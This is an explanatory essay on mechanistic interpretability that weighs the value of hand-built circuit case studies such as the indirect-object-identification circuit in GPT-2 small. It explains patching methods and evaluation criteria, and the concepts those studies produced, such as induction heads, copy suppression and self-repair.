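# Are hand-built circuit case studies still a productive kind of interpretability research?

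## What is a hand-built circuit case study?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In a circuit case study, one of the field's standard products, researchers pick a single narrow behaviour of a language model, find the small set of internal parts that produces it (the circuit), and explain what each part contributes. In a hand-built case study, people work out this explanation themselves, component by component, for a model that was trained in the ordinary way.

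The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Many similar studies followed, and researchers now disagree about whether they are still worth the effort. Critics say that the studies are slow and that the tasks are easy and cover little of what models do. They would rather work on algorithms that find circuits automatically, replacements for a model's components that are easier to interpret, or tests with practical benefits. Defenders answer that case studies gave the field many of its concepts, as well as worked examples that researchers use to check newer methods.

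The 2022 study is a good example of what the work involves, and other researchers still build on it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), for instance, takes its test components on GPT-2 small from that circuit because earlier work had already established what each head does.

### The parts of the model

A GPT language model takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The John and Mary sentence has fourteen tokens, with "John" at positions 2 and 10, "Mary" at position 4 and the final "to" at position 14.

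The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another through it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, has twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron), for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Researchers label each head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

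An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. The head computes a query at the position where it will write, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and each key determines each position's share of attention, and the shares add up to one. The head then averages the values, weighted by these shares, and adds the result to the stream at the position where it writes. A plot of the shares, called the head's attention pattern, is often the first clue to what the head does. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one through the later head's query, keys or values, and the IOI study relies on that distinction throughout.

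An MLP works on each token position separately, transforming the information there and adding the result to the stream at that position. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much a particular head raised the score for "Mary".

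This makes the model a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges show which outputs feed which inputs. A circuit is a small subgraph that produces one behaviour. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou et al., 2024), the word first referred to connections between features, the human-readable properties that a model's activations encode, and later work extended it to connections between whole components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, far too many for anyone to interpret one at a time. It also notes that in most circuit studies, researchers first find the components and connections that matter by intervening on them, then interpret the role of each.

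### A task and a way to score it

Wang and colleagues, mostly at Redwood Research, called their task indirect object identification (IOI). A sentence names two people, repeats one name as the giver of something, and stops just before the receiver's name. The researchers chose this task partly because a simple procedure solves it.

To get many examples of one behaviour, the researchers wrote fifteen sentence templates and filled them from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. Each template had two versions, with the giver's name first or second in the opening clause. Every inserted word was a single token, so that each grammatical role fell at a predictable position and activations from different sentences lined up. In the study's labels, IO is the indirect object ("Mary"), S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject ("John"), and END is the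 last token, where the model makes its prediction.

The main score is the logit difference, the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. A component that makes names in general more likely, raising both logits equally, doesn't change the score, so the score measures only the choice between the two names. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 for Mary over John. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because many words other than names can follow "gave a drink to".

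### Ablation and patching

The simplest way to find out whether a component matters is to remove its contribution, which researchers call ablation. Setting the output to zero is crude because later components may depend on its usual level. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, so they replaced the output with an average instead. An average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name occurs twice, which is exactly what the model needs. To remove that information but keep the grammar, they averaged over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to".

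Activation patching is more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some of a model's activations during one run with activations stored from a run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher stores its activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. If nothing changes, the information was elsewhere.

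Researchers can make the swap in either direction, and the results may differ. Suppose that either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Spoiling one of them in a good run changes nothing, so researchers would miss both, but restoring one in a spoiled run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, spoiling one reveals its role, but restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back.

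Ordinary patching has a further weakness, which is that a change to one head spreads to everything downstream. The experiment cannot separate a head that acts on the answer directly from one that works through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to deal with this. Take a sending head and a receiver, for example the queries of some later head. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on its three-name counterpart, and store all the activations.
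2. Run the IOI sentence again with every head frozen at its stored value, except the sender, which gets its value from the three-name sentence. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. Save the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run the IOI sentence a last time, overwrite only the receiver with the saved value, and let everything after it proceed normally.

Any change in the logit difference then comes from the route between that sender and that receiver that passes through no other head. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

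### Working back from the answer

The first step was to path patch from each head directly to the logits. This showed that only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

At END, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, which suggested that they copy it. But a head can attend to a name without copying it, so Wang and colleagues simulated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For these three heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues named them the Name Mover Heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 do the reverse, lowering the score of whichever name they attend to. It is unclear why a model would contain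 these Negative Name Movers, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the prediction less confident and so limit the loss when it is wrong.

Path patching into the Name Movers' queries identified four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, that steer the Name Movers towards Mary and away from John. Disrupting their contributions made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John", which is why the four heads are called S-Inhibition Heads. They act at the END position and attend mostly to the second "John".

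What they pass on could be the identity of the name to avoid, its location, or both. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues built six sets of sentences in which the name information was intact, random or reversed and the position information was intact or reversed, and patched the heads' outputs from each set. A simple sum fitted the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

Here P is 1 when the position signal is intact and −1 when it is reversed, and T is 1, 0 or −1 when the name signal is intact, random or reversed. The position signal affects the score more than twice as much as the name signal. It appears to encode relative position, because lengthening the start of the sentence while keeping the distance between the two mentions of the subject did not change the score.

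Tracing the circuit back one more step led to heads that act at the second "John". Some, called Duplicate Token Heads, attend to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which attend to the token just after it. Elhage and colleagues had described induction heads in small models a year earlier. In a text that runs A, B, and later A again, an induction head finds the B that followed the first A and raises the score for another B. It depends on a Previous Token Head that has already written, at B's position, which token came before. In this circuit, the induction heads supply a pointer to the first "John", and their prediction of the word after it isn't needed.

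Wang and colleagues found the last class of heads by accident. To check whether they had missed any copies of the three Name Movers, they ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over their role. They kept the eight heads with the largest effect after the ablation and called them Backup Name Movers, although the eight vary and only four closely resemble the originals.

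| Class | Heads | Acts at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 | writes which token came before |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | points back to the earlier mention |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | points to the earlier mention by way of the token after it |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | turns the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
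| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | copies the name it attends to |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | mostly copies names once the Name Movers are gone |

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, which is 18% of the model's heads. But each head matters only at particular positions, and if we count pairs of a head and a position, the circuit is 1.1% of the total.

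Wang and colleagues summarize the circuit as a three-step algorithm: identify the names so far, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. In the John and Mary sentence, the Previous Token Heads write at "and", position 3, that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", position 10, the Duplicate Token Heads attend to position 2 and write its location into the stream. The Induction Heads, also at position 10, use what the Previous Token Heads wrote to find "and", and add a second pointer to position 2. Together these heads detect the repetition. At the final "to", the S-Inhibition Heads fetch that information from position 10 and write it into the Name Movers' queries, which suppresses their attention to John. The Name Movers then attend to position 4 and copy "Mary" into the output. The circuit matches the algorithm least closely at the first step, because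 the heads there detect a repeated token rather than list the names.

### Testing the explanation

A plausible explanation of what 26 heads do could still be wrong or incomplete. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for checking one, and most later studies use at least one of the three. In what follows, G is the full model and C is the circuit. The average logit difference is m(C) when every head outside C is ablated, and m(G) when nothing is ablated.

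A circuit is faithful if it performs like the model, meaning that the gap between their scores, |m(G) − m(C)|, is small. For the IOI circuit, the gap was 0.46 and the model's score was 3.56, so the study reports that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

Later work usually prefers a ratio. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

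(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with all its components ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit 1. The ratio is (3 − 1) / (4 − 1), or about 0.67. Dividing 3 by 4 would have given 0.75 and credited the circuit with a point that the model scores with nothing in it. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 that it matches the model. Values above 1 are possible as well: a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer could score 4.6 in this example, for a faithfulness of 1.2. Whether that is good news depends on the aim. It suits someone looking for the parts that help with a task, and should worry someone who wants to describe everything the model does on it.

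A faithful circuit can still leave out mechanisms that the model uses. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for a task, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one of them matches the model perfectly. Completeness is meant to detect this omission. For every set K of components in the circuit C, the gap |m(C∖K) − m(G∖K)| should be small, where G is the full model, m is the task metric, and ∖K means "with K removed as well". In this example, if K is the mechanism that the researchers found, removing it makes the circuit fail, but the model can still do the task with the other mechanism, so the gap is large.

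Minimality requires that a circuit C contain no unnecessary components. For every component v in C, there should be a set K of other components in C for which |m(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − m(C∖K)| is large. In other words, removing v should make a large difference to m once K has been removed. The test removes K first because some components are redundant. For example, a backup head looks idle until the heads it backs up are removed.

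The IOI circuit did well on minimality, though some heads passed only narrowly. Every head accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference under some condition. Removing S-Inhibition head 7.9 after the other three heads in its class lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.24, while removing Backup Name Mover 9.0 lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41.

The circuit did worse on completeness. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But a greedy search, which adds one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the effect the circuit is supposed to explain. One such subset combined two Name Movers with two induction heads and a Previous Token Head, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why that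 combination should matter.

The same study shows that faithfulness alone is weak evidence for a circuit. A smaller circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others matched the model more closely than the full circuit did, with a faithfulness gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46. But it did clearly worse on completeness when heads were removed at random or class by class. When a greedy search chose which heads to remove, both circuits did about equally badly.

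The largest gap in the study is the MLPs. Wang and colleagues never ablated them when they tested the circuit, so the 87% is for 26 heads working together with all twelve MLPs. In a separate check, removing the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. Removing any other one had little effect, but removing the other eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The task therefore depends on something in those layers that the study doesn't identify. The study also doesn't explain how the S-Inhibition Heads come to attend where they do, or how induction heads produce a position signal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backup heads result from a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but this is a guess. The algorithm is best read as an account of how information about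 names moves between positions, since it explains much less about what happens to that information at each position.

### The studies that followed

Other groups applied the same pattern to new behaviours. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) examines how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Its circuit consists of seven attention heads feeding four MLPs, which make the comparison, and it recovers 89.5% of the model's performance. Heimersheim and Janiak's docstring study used a four-layer toy model without MLPs. Its eight-head circuit picks the right argument name in a Python function's documentation 42% of the time, against 56% for the full model. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024), which cites the docstring study as a forerunner, identifies eight heads in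 GPT-2 small that produce three-letter acronyms and do so slightly better alone than with the rest of the model running. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) examines how the larger GPT-2 medium names the colour of an object from a list. Of the 32 most important heads compared, 25 also served the IOI task. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) covers the largest model in this group, Llama-7B, and traces how it keeps track of which object is in which box. A version of the minimality test reduced the circuit from 90 heads to 72. Its measured faithfulness was 1.00, again with every MLP left in place.

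### What "productive" could mean

People who disagree about whether this work is still productive often want different things from it. Some want concepts that carry over to other models and tasks. Wang and colleagues defend their study on this ground, comparing it to biologists' work on model organisms, where close study of one species reveals things that hold for many. A case study with a faulty circuit diagram can still provide such concepts. If other models also contain heads that copy names, or heads that take over for missing ones, those concepts are useful even if the list of 26 heads is wrong.

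A stricter standard is that the explanation must be reliable. It should be correct for this behaviour in this model, and it should hold up on prompts and interventions that the researchers did not use to build it. The IOI study's results are mixed on this standard, because its circuit scored well on faithfulness but poorly on completeness under the hardest test.

Knowing the circuit should also have practical benefits. It should help someone predict a failure, fix a fault or settle a safety question better or sooner than they could from the model's outputs alone. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to write sentences that cause the model to make mistakes, but they concede that a determined person could have found them without it.

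## What concepts have case studies given the field?

The best argument for hand-built case studies is that they revealed things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers trying to explain how a model completes one kind of sentence found new types of attention head and new ways for heads to interact, and other researchers then found some of these in different models and on different tasks. The record is uneven, though, and some of the credit belongs to work that wasn't strictly a case study.

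### Induction heads

Induction heads are the most widely used concept to come from case studies. Elhage and colleagues found them while taking apart tiny models with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. They wanted to understand whole models rather than one chosen behaviour, but as in the later case studies, people worked out by hand what each head did.

Neel Nanda explained induction heads on the podcast AXRP (2023) using the name "James Bond". When "James" appears a second time, the induction head attends to the earlier "Bond" and raises the score for "Bond" as the next token. It can find the earlier "Bond" because a previous token head has stored information there about the token before it, "James". This takes two layers because a head in the first layer has no information about the neighbours of each earlier token.

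Induction heads are also easy to spot. When a long passage repeats, every token in the second copy attends back by the same distance, which produces a diagonal stripe in a plot of the attention pattern. Nanda, who joined the team after the discovery, guesses that the stripe is one reason induction heads were among the first things the team found.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then studied 34 transformers of different sizes in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). The weights of larger models are hard to read, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and must raise that token's score. Because the tokens are random, a head can't pass by memorizing which words go together. They also measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's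 predictions as it gets more text, by comparing its prediction error at the 50th and 500th tokens. The heads and the improvement appeared together, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. When the researchers changed the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads appeared, the improvement shifted with them.

The existence of induction heads is well established. According to Nanda, the team found them in every transformer it examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, if the term includes fuzzier heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. That claim is less secure, because ablations support it in small models but the researchers rate their evidence for large ones as correlational.

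Later researchers adopted the concept of an induction head more than the theory. Nanda writes in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (2024) that nothing important in the field has properly built on the 2022 paper, although everyone should know what an induction head is. Researchers outside interpretability have also used the idea. On the podcast, Nanda recalled a paper on a rival to the transformer that emphasized a comparison with induction heads, and he worried that such research might help developers build more powerful models.

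### From negative heads to copy suppression

The IOI study found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the score of the right name, but offered only a guess at the reason. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained much of this behavior by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. When earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 detects the prediction, attends to the earlier appearance, and lowers the token's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. In an IOI sentence, the right answer is also a word that has already appeared, so when the Name Movers predict "Mary", the head lowers its score in the same way.

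McDougall and colleagues checked this account against the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten that the head suppressed most. For 95.7%, a prediction of the token matched that token's own key better than any other. They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and measured how much of its effect was left:

effect explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head removed)

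D is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. The result was 76.9%, meaning the stripped-down head changed the model's predictions only 23.1% as much as removing the head's direct contribution did.

This is an unusually full explanation of one component on a broad sample of text, but it doesn't predict when the head will act or how strongly. Nanda, who supervised the project, later wrote that the analysis was less complete than the team had hoped. The team found no examples of the head doing anything else, but he didn't know how to interpret the part of its effect they couldn't explain.

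The new account also explained why Olsson and colleagues had found heads that recognize a repeated sequence and then suppress its expected continuation, the opposite of what an induction head does. McDougall and colleagues tested GPT-2 small's heads for this behaviour on random tokens and for copy suppression on IOI sentences, and head 10.7 ranked first on both tests. Two groups had given the same mechanism different names because each had seen it on a different narrow set of prompts.

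Results from other models make the older name look even less apt. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. Pythia's copy suppression heads help with the IOI task. By the time they act, both names in the sentence have high scores, and they lower the score of the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found a negative head that attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers its score, and no other head contributed more to the right answer. A search for heads that hurt performance would have missed these heads.

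### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. This was the first known example of self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. Self-repair matters well beyond the IOI task because ablation is a standard way to measure a component's importance, and an important component can look almost useless if other heads compensate for its loss.

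Copy suppression is part of the explanation. The Name Movers' prediction of "Mary" normally triggers the negative heads, so without the Name Movers there is less to suppress, and "Mary" regains some of its score. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component's contribution to the logit difference increased after the ablation. They calculated a component's share of the repair by dividing its increase by the sum of the increases over all later components. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair.

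Backup Name Movers normally attend less to a name while the Name Movers are copying it, and more once that copying stops. Removing the residual stream direction that stands for "Mary" from the Name Movers' output changed most backup heads very little, so they must respond to some other signal, which the study doesn't identify.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, the training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Nanda's list describes two later studies that make this less likely and suggest that self-repair is more general. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found self-repair in models trained without dropout. Rushing and colleagues found it on ordinary text as well as on narrow tasks. They traced part of it to a step that rescales the residual stream just before the logits. Removing a component can shrink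 the stream, and the rescaling then amplifies whatever is left. This accounts for up to 30% of the repair in extreme cases. Nanda calls self-repair "a mess" of several mechanisms, only some of which researchers have identified. The concept has been very useful as a warning about ablation, though it is still incomplete as an explanation.

### Heads that pass on a position

Wang and colleagues also found heads that pass on pointers, which give the location of a piece of information instead of the information itself. The S-Inhibition Heads mostly send the Name Movers the position to avoid. To find the source of this signal, the researchers patched the original run with outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads from sentences with the names in different positions. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads directly. Patching in outputs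 from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

This use was surprising because induction heads were known for predicting the next word, and it shows the limits of naming a component after its best-known behaviour. Tigges and colleagues found position signals in Pythia too. When they removed the position information from S-Inhibition Heads but left the name information, the logit difference fell and the Name Movers attended less to the correct name.

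### Do the same parts turn up elsewhere?

If every task had its own machinery, a catalogue of circuits would be as hard to understand as the model itself. Merullo and colleagues tested whether tasks share machinery in GPT-2 medium by comparing IOI with their coloured-objects task, in which a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and ask for the colour of one of them. In both tasks, the model must choose one of several words in the text and copy it. The two circuits shared 78% of their most important heads, and the heads that copied names also copied colours. The coloured-objects circuit had three "content gatherer" heads, which collect information about the object in question, in place of three inhibition heads and a negative head. Merullo and colleagues took the term "content gatherer" from Lieberum and colleagues' case study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter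 language model.

On this task, GPT-2 medium always names one of the three colours but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over all three colours, so they don't help the model choose. To make these heads behave as they do in IOI, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative head to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

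This wasn't a practical repair, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong to change the heads. Changing the negative head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, which is unsurprising because that head lowers the score of anything it attends to. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and this result is more informative because the mover heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. They attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. A relationship between heads that researchers had found using sentences about names therefore held on a quite different kind of prompt.

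The 78% is probably close to a best case, because Merullo and colleagues chose the coloured-objects task for seeming to need a similar strategy. Two less similar tasks in the same model shared less with the IOI circuit. The greater-than task shared 3 of its 18 components (16.7%), and a task that asks for the capital of a country shared 4 of its 16 (25%), all of them mover heads. Larger models reused fewer individual heads even for the two similar tasks. IOI and coloured objects had five of their top ten heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as movers on the coloured-objects task, but they were no longer among the most important heads. In larger models, the type of head seems to recur rather than the specific head, so a list of head numbers is of little use outside the model it came from.

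Tigges and colleagues found something similar during training. They studied Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens, and tracked the types of heads that earlier case studies had described. At every model size that learned the IOI task, Name Movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance. But individual heads didn't keep the same roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, though the model continued to do the task well.

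Tigges and colleagues also measured each step of the IOI circuit separately to see whether the algorithm had changed. They ablated the heads that the step is supposed to depend on, then divided the effect by that of ablating every component that could have contributed. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and none changed sharply as heads joined and left the circuit. The main steps were also present in the larger models, with small differences. For instance, the 160-million-parameter model used no Duplicate Token Heads, but others did. All of these models come from one family with the same architecture and training data, and the tasks were simple enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

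### Methods that came out of the studies

The IOI study also changed how researchers test explanations. Merullo et al. and Tigges et al. both used its path patching to compare circuits. Another method came out of a mistake in an early version of the study, in which Wang et al. computed their ablation averages over IOI sentences. This made the heads that detect the repeated name look unimportant.

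Problems like this led Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research to develop causal scrubbing, a stricter test of an explanation. An explanation implies that certain changes inside the model shouldn't affect the behaviour. If a head plays no part in the behaviour, for example, researchers should be able to replace its output with its output on another, random input. If a head responds only to the previous token, they should be able to swap its output between any two prompts in which that token is "cat". Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at once and measures how much performance drops. A large drop means the explanation has left something out. In his list, Nanda calls it his favourite attempt to measure how good an explanation is, but adds that it is painful to implement and that simpler ablations are usually good enough in practice.

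Causal scrubbing, a more demanding test, soon showed that the textbook account of induction heads described a real mechanism but was too simple. Nanda told AXRP that the heads in a two-layer model did worse than expected when Redwood let them match only the current token, and much better when they could also use the few tokens before it. If a newspaper page repeats the headline "Red cat found in Berkeley", an earlier "Red cat found in" is much better evidence that "Berkeley" comes next than an earlier "in" alone.

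### Which concepts lasted?

Chan and Nanda both wrote retrospective reviews of the IOI study, and they praised it mostly for what it made possible. Chan had serious reservations about the task and the circuit, but he valued the study as one of the first attempts to explain a nontrivial behaviour in a real language model when most such work used toy models. He thought that the many circuit studies it inspired had been valuable on balance, and that its early mistake with averages was a useful lesson. Nanda called it one of his favourite interpretability papers of 2022. He had first seen backup heads and negative heads there, and he argued that one example is enough to prove that such a thing exists. Both also credited the paper with helping to make the field respectable, as one of the first two of its kind at a leading machine learning conference. Neither reviewer was disinterested, since Chan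 had helped to answer the paper's peer reviewers and Nanda had supervised the copy suppression study that grew out of it.

Their argument is strongest for the concepts that later researchers tested and changed. Induction heads and copy suppression have both passed tests on random tokens, which are very different from the prompts where they were first found, and researchers have also found self-repair on ordinary text. Mover heads are less certain. Tigges and colleagues describe Name Movers as specific to IOI-like tasks, and nobody has worked out what these heads do across all text. But in GPT-2 medium they copy colours and capital cities as well as names, so the "name" in the label probably reflects the prompts that Wang and colleagues used.

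Later studies did not take up every finding. For example, Wang and colleagues described in an appendix a Backup Name Mover that seemed to track and copy the subjects of clauses, but it never became a type that others looked for. Work on MLPs has produced even fewer lasting concepts. The greater-than study gave MLPs the central role, but Tigges and colleagues left them out when they tracked components through training because researchers understand so little about what those MLPs do more generally. Nearly all the vocabulary that case studies have given the field describes attention heads, which move information, rather than how a model transforms it.

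Much of a case study's value has also come from being first. In his review, Nanda already saw diminishing returns from searching for further circuits, although he still wanted a collection of at least ten. In his 2024 list, he saw little value in more manual studies of the IOI kind on small models, a view that is consistent with thinking the original IOI study was excellent.

### Would an automated search have found them?

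Automated circuit discovery might have found many of the same heads. McDougall and colleagues warn that some methods search only for components that help with a task and so miss negative heads, and that backup heads make measurements of importance unreliable. The first problem is easy to fix. Tigges and colleagues used an algorithm that ranks connections by the size of their effect, whether it helps or hurts. Backup heads are harder to find because they do little until another component fails. But Wang and colleagues found them by ablating the Name Movers and repeating their search, and a program could do the same if someone thought to include that step.

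Selecting a head doesn't explain what it does. Tigges and colleagues used a search algorithm to choose the components, then used tests from earlier case studies to find out which were Name Movers, induction heads or copy suppression heads. Those tests are now easy to automate, but someone first had to notice the behaviours they test for. Without them, the researchers would have seen heads entering and leaving the circuit during training, but not that the circuit's algorithm stayed much the same.

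A ranking of heads would have helped even less with pointers, because it would have picked out the same S-Inhibition Heads whether they were passing on a name or a position. Wang and colleagues could tell the difference only because they suspected there were two signals and wrote sentences to separate them.

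## Do the chosen tasks represent what language models do?

Mover heads and induction heads recur across several tasks, but researchers chose most of those tasks because they expected to succeed with them. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this in a post accompanying the IOI study, where they called their approach "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. They warned that choosing tasks this way favours behaviours that are easy to interpret, and that IOI is probably a poor guide to how hard interpretability is in general.

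### Why researchers choose crisp tasks

Researchers chose these tasks for technical reasons. Wang and colleagues argued that a model has to carry out a crisp, algorithmic task in discrete steps, which are more likely to produce a circuit with discrete parts. Such a task is also more likely to depend on one circuit than on a collection of circuits that vary with the prompt. It also suits patching, which works best when researchers can generate hundreds of sentences that differ in a single respect. Researchers can easily write a version of the John and Mary sentence with no repeated name, but a matching counterpart is much harder to write for a behaviour like continuing a news story in the right tone.

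Researchers who study only tasks with discrete steps will keep finding circuits with discrete parts, and won't learn how common such circuits are. Wang and colleagues suspected that they are uncommon, and guessed that most language model behaviours consist of huge numbers of correlations and rules of thumb spread across the network. Even their results on IOI weren't entirely clean. The logit difference had a standard deviation of about 40%, which they couldn't explain, and they thought the sentence templates probably used subtly different circuits, of which they had found the most active.

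IOI also seems to be rare in ordinary text. One researcher at Redwood, who had skimmed at least 10,000 passages from a public collection of web pages, considered the exact pattern marginal. This is an impression rather than a count, but it fits with the researchers having built the IOI sentences from templates. Later studies kept to similarly convenient tasks. The accompanying post asked readers for more algorithmic tasks that GPT-2 small could do, and the later work on years, acronyms, function arguments and coloured objects used prompts with a fixed form and answers that are easy to mark.

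In his review of the IOI study, Lawrence Chan suggested that the field's early reliance on algorithmic tasks had drawn attention away from memorization, loose heuristics and the statistics of short word sequences. Nguyen's *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* studies such statistics directly, testing how well simple rules built from counts of short token sequences in the training data approximate a transformer's predictions. These rules describe how a prediction depends on the preceding text, but they don't identify which heads and MLPs produce it.

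### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Arithmetic seems an ideal example of a task chosen because it is easy to study, since every problem has one right answer and schoolchildren learn a step-by-step method for finding it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) examined how four language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and found nothing like the school method.

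The researchers began in the usual way, by replacing each component's output with its output on a different sum. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads carried the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the model produced the answer there. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. The researchers then went further than most case studies and examined individual neurons in the MLPs. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, which can raise the scores of particular tokens. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to do the arithmetic.

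Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain range. The model answers 226 − 68 with 158 because many neurons each raise that number's score a little, and no single neuron works out the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

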